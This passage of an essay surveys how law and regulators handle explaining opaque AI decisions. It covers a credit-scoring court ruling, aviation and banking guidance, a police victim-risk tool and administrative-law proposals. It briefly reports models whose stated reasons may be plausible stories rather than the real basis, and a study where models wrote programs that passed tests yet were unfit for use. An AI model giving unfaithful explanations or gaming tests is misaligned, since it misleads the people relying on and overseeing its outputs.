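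A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too poor. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show that part to the authority or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

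The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if her income had been €150 a month higher. Anyone who can rerun the model can work this out without access to its internals.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. A rerun of the real model meets that standard, but an approximate imitation might not. The ruling does not require the explanation to be complete, which is sensible because Suzuki and Wang's theorem implies that a complete one may be too long for anyone to follow when the model is complex.

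### Aviation

The arrival system would fall under aviation rules. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules about AI safety components in civil aviation. The regulation defines a safety component as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. A component that only improves efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous.

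On this definition, the arrival-time predictor is probably a safety component only if the separation checker uses the predictor's positions. The sequence planner would probably count either way, because some unsafe plans can pass the checker. The law therefore singles out parts according to what depends on them, much as the middle position does. But it requires only that people be able to interpret the outputs of those parts, not that they understand how the parts work.

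The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. It covers systems that assist a human or work in a team with one, and it separates two kinds of explanation by audience:

- **Development and post-operational explainability** is for engineers, certifying authorities and accident investigators. They need enough detail to check the design or reconstruct what happened, so the system has to record the relevant data.
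- **Operational explainability** is for pilots, controllers and other users. They need information that is relevant to the task, at a suitable level of detail, and early enough to act on.

One explanation could not serve both an investigator and a controller well. The investigator might spend a month on the planner's logs, while a controller with two minutes to accept a plan may need to know only that a runway closure changed the landing order.

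EASA also separates the learned part from the system that contains it. For the learned part, developers must show that their data are correct and representative, that training was sound, and that the model performs well on data not used in training. They must define the conditions in which the model may operate, and the system must monitor whether its inputs stay within them. For the whole system, they must define what it does and how people will use it, and assess what would happen if it failed.

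In its guidance, EASA expects that developers will not always be able to explain the learned part of a system well enough. They may then need to limit the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring that part while it runs and switching to a backup. EASA therefore treats explanation as one part of a safety case, and other parts can compensate for weaknesses in it.

The guidance containing this concession covers only models that stop learning before approval, so it would not cover the arrival system Bieger and Thórisson imagined, which has components that keep learning in use. An airport could freeze the planner and submit each retrained version for approval, but the system would then lose much of the ability to adapt that made it attractive.

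### Banking

Bank supervisors have dealt with opaque models for longer than most regulators, because banks use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and calculate how much capital they need. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which shaped practice for more than a decade. The agencies asked banks for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people independent of the model's developers and competent enough to find its limitations. These reviewers examine whether the model's design makes sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes.

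Because outside suppliers might not reveal their code, the guidance let banks that bought their models rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others. These tests also work on a model that is opaque rather than secret.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23, in force since 2024, allows banks to count poor explainability as part of a model's complexity. A more complex model goes into a higher risk tier and receives closer review, so banks may still use an opaque model, but doing so takes more work.

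*Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio, Restoy and Yong for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, points out that existing guidance rarely mentions explainability but often assumes it. It adds that current explanation methods can be inaccurate and unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors might accept a complex model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. For models that determine a bank's capital, the safeguards could include using the models only for certain types of risk or setting a minimum for the result.

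An output floor works much like the separation checker. Banks weight each asset by its risk, and the total determines their minimum capital. Under the international Basel III rules, a bank's own models cannot reduce this total below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. The floor limits the damage from a model that underestimates risk, even if no one can explain why it does so. It does not protect a borrower whom the model wrongly rejects, so supervisors who rely on a floor still need separate rules on explaining decisions. US law, for example, requires lenders to give the specific reasons for refusing credit.

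### A general-purpose model inside a police tool

These rules are easiest to apply when one company builds a model for one purpose. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose models undermine them. They write about British policing, but a police force in the EU would face the same difficulties.

Suppose a software company rents a language model and builds a tool that reads reports of domestic abuse and rates each victim's risk of further violence. The AI Act lists police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime as a high-risk use. The tool gives one woman a low rating, with a paragraph of reasons, and an officer decides not to send anyone to her home. She asks why. Under Article 86, the police force owes her the explanation, unless national law restricts the right for this kind of police work. But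 the knowledge she needs is divided among three organisations:

| Organisation | What it has | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The weights, the activations and the training records | How the model works in general, as far as anyone knows |
| Tool maker | The model's instructions, the logs, and the ability to run the model | What the tool did with the report, and which changes would alter the rating |
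| Police force | The case file and the officer's account | How much the rating influenced the decision |

Relins and Birks note that a force using a model through a supplier's online interface cannot see the model's internals. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) identify the same barrier in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, since most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations. The force does have the tool's paragraph of reasons, but Relins and Birks warn that it may be only the most plausible story the model could produce. If the force copied that paragraph into its reply, the woman might be satisfied with an explanation that isn't true.

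The amended AI Act is meant to move information along this chain. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information, technical access and other help it will provide, and can be fined under Regulation 2026/1744 if it does not. But the help need only reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A supplier cannot provide an explanation that nobody has, so in practice the agreement might cover known weaknesses, test results and the right to run further tests.

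A police force could bypass the software company by giving a general chatbot its own instructions for rating victims. The force would then probably become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's maker would normally have to share documentation and known failures with the force, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, in which case the force would have the most duties despite having the least information.

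Relins and Birks are right that nobody in this chain can fully explain the rating, but the tool maker can still offer the kind of explanation the Court accepted in *Dun & Bradstreet*. The GDPR does not govern this sort of police work, but the method is the same. The tool maker could change "no earlier reports" to "two earlier reports" and run each version 100 times, since the model's answers vary. If the share of high ratings rises from 12% to 71%, the lack of earlier reports probably affected the original rating, regardless of the reasons given in the tool's paragraph.

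This works less well than it does for a credit score. A credit model might have 20 numerical inputs, which a tester can change one at a time. A report is free text, so the tester has to guess which details matter, and changing one fact may also change the tone of the account. If the supplier has replaced the model since the decision, the test would also examine a different procedure. The contract would need to require the supplier to keep the old version available for as long as people can challenge its decisions.

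Relins and Birks also doubt that an officer can check the tool's work. An officer can weigh a risk score against information the model lacks, but can find a mistake in a finished analysis only by working out the right analysis, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. This objection is serious, but it rests on the assumption that checking an analysis always takes as much work as producing one. If the tool links each statement to a line in the report, the officer can quickly see whether the line supports it. Omissions are harder to catch, because the officer would have to read the whole report to notice that the tool had left out a threat.

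Automatic checks are not enough either. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which models wrote programs that passed their tests but were often unfit for use.

The paper recommends that police prefer narrow tools where they are available, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed ways to evaluate them for specific police tasks. It would also treat a whole system as general-purpose if a general model performs any step in it, because that step's properties carry through to the output. This is a useful reminder to check what a tool contains, but the rule seems too broad. If a model only copies a date from a form, and a clerk can compare the two at a glance, the rest of the system can still be measured. The paper argues from the nature of the technology and from other people's findings, and does not test a police tool.

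### Whether AI could be easier to review than officials

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is much more hopeful about AI in government. He argues that US administrative law has faced the same dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Government needs experts to manage complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts do. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during one technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

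Courts and Congress responded by demanding records, reasons and procedures, which have themselves become hard to follow. A recent revision of one air pollution limit took three years and drew 700,000 public comments, and the agency wrote a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could help overseers search such records, translate technical material and find the assumptions a decision depends on.

He proposes three rules for agencies that use AI themselves. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording a system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Courts would defer to an agency because it had properly audited its AI, rather than because of its expertise. All three rules concern the system and its conduct, and none requires anyone to understand the model's weights. One audit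 can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

The comparison with human officials has some merit, because an agency that keeps the version of the model it used can rerun a decision for a court with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official. Caputo also suggests that advances in interpretability and related fields may one day allow forms of verification that are impossible with human administrators, but he calls this speculative.

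However, even if an audit shows that a system decides 98% of cases correctly, a person whose claim it rejected still doesn't know whether hers is among the 2% it got wrong. She needs a reason for the decision in her case, of the kind Article 86 provides for, and a court that deferred to the audit might never look for one.

Caputo disagrees with Relins and Birks mainly about whether the remedy is available. He believes that agencies could build the basic arrangements with current AI, if it is tested for each field of use. Relins and Birks reply, in effect, that nobody has yet worked out how to do that testing for police work. A police force could now fill in the dossier's parts on the system's purpose and versions, but it would have little reliable evidence for the evaluation part, which a court would most need before deferring to the audit.
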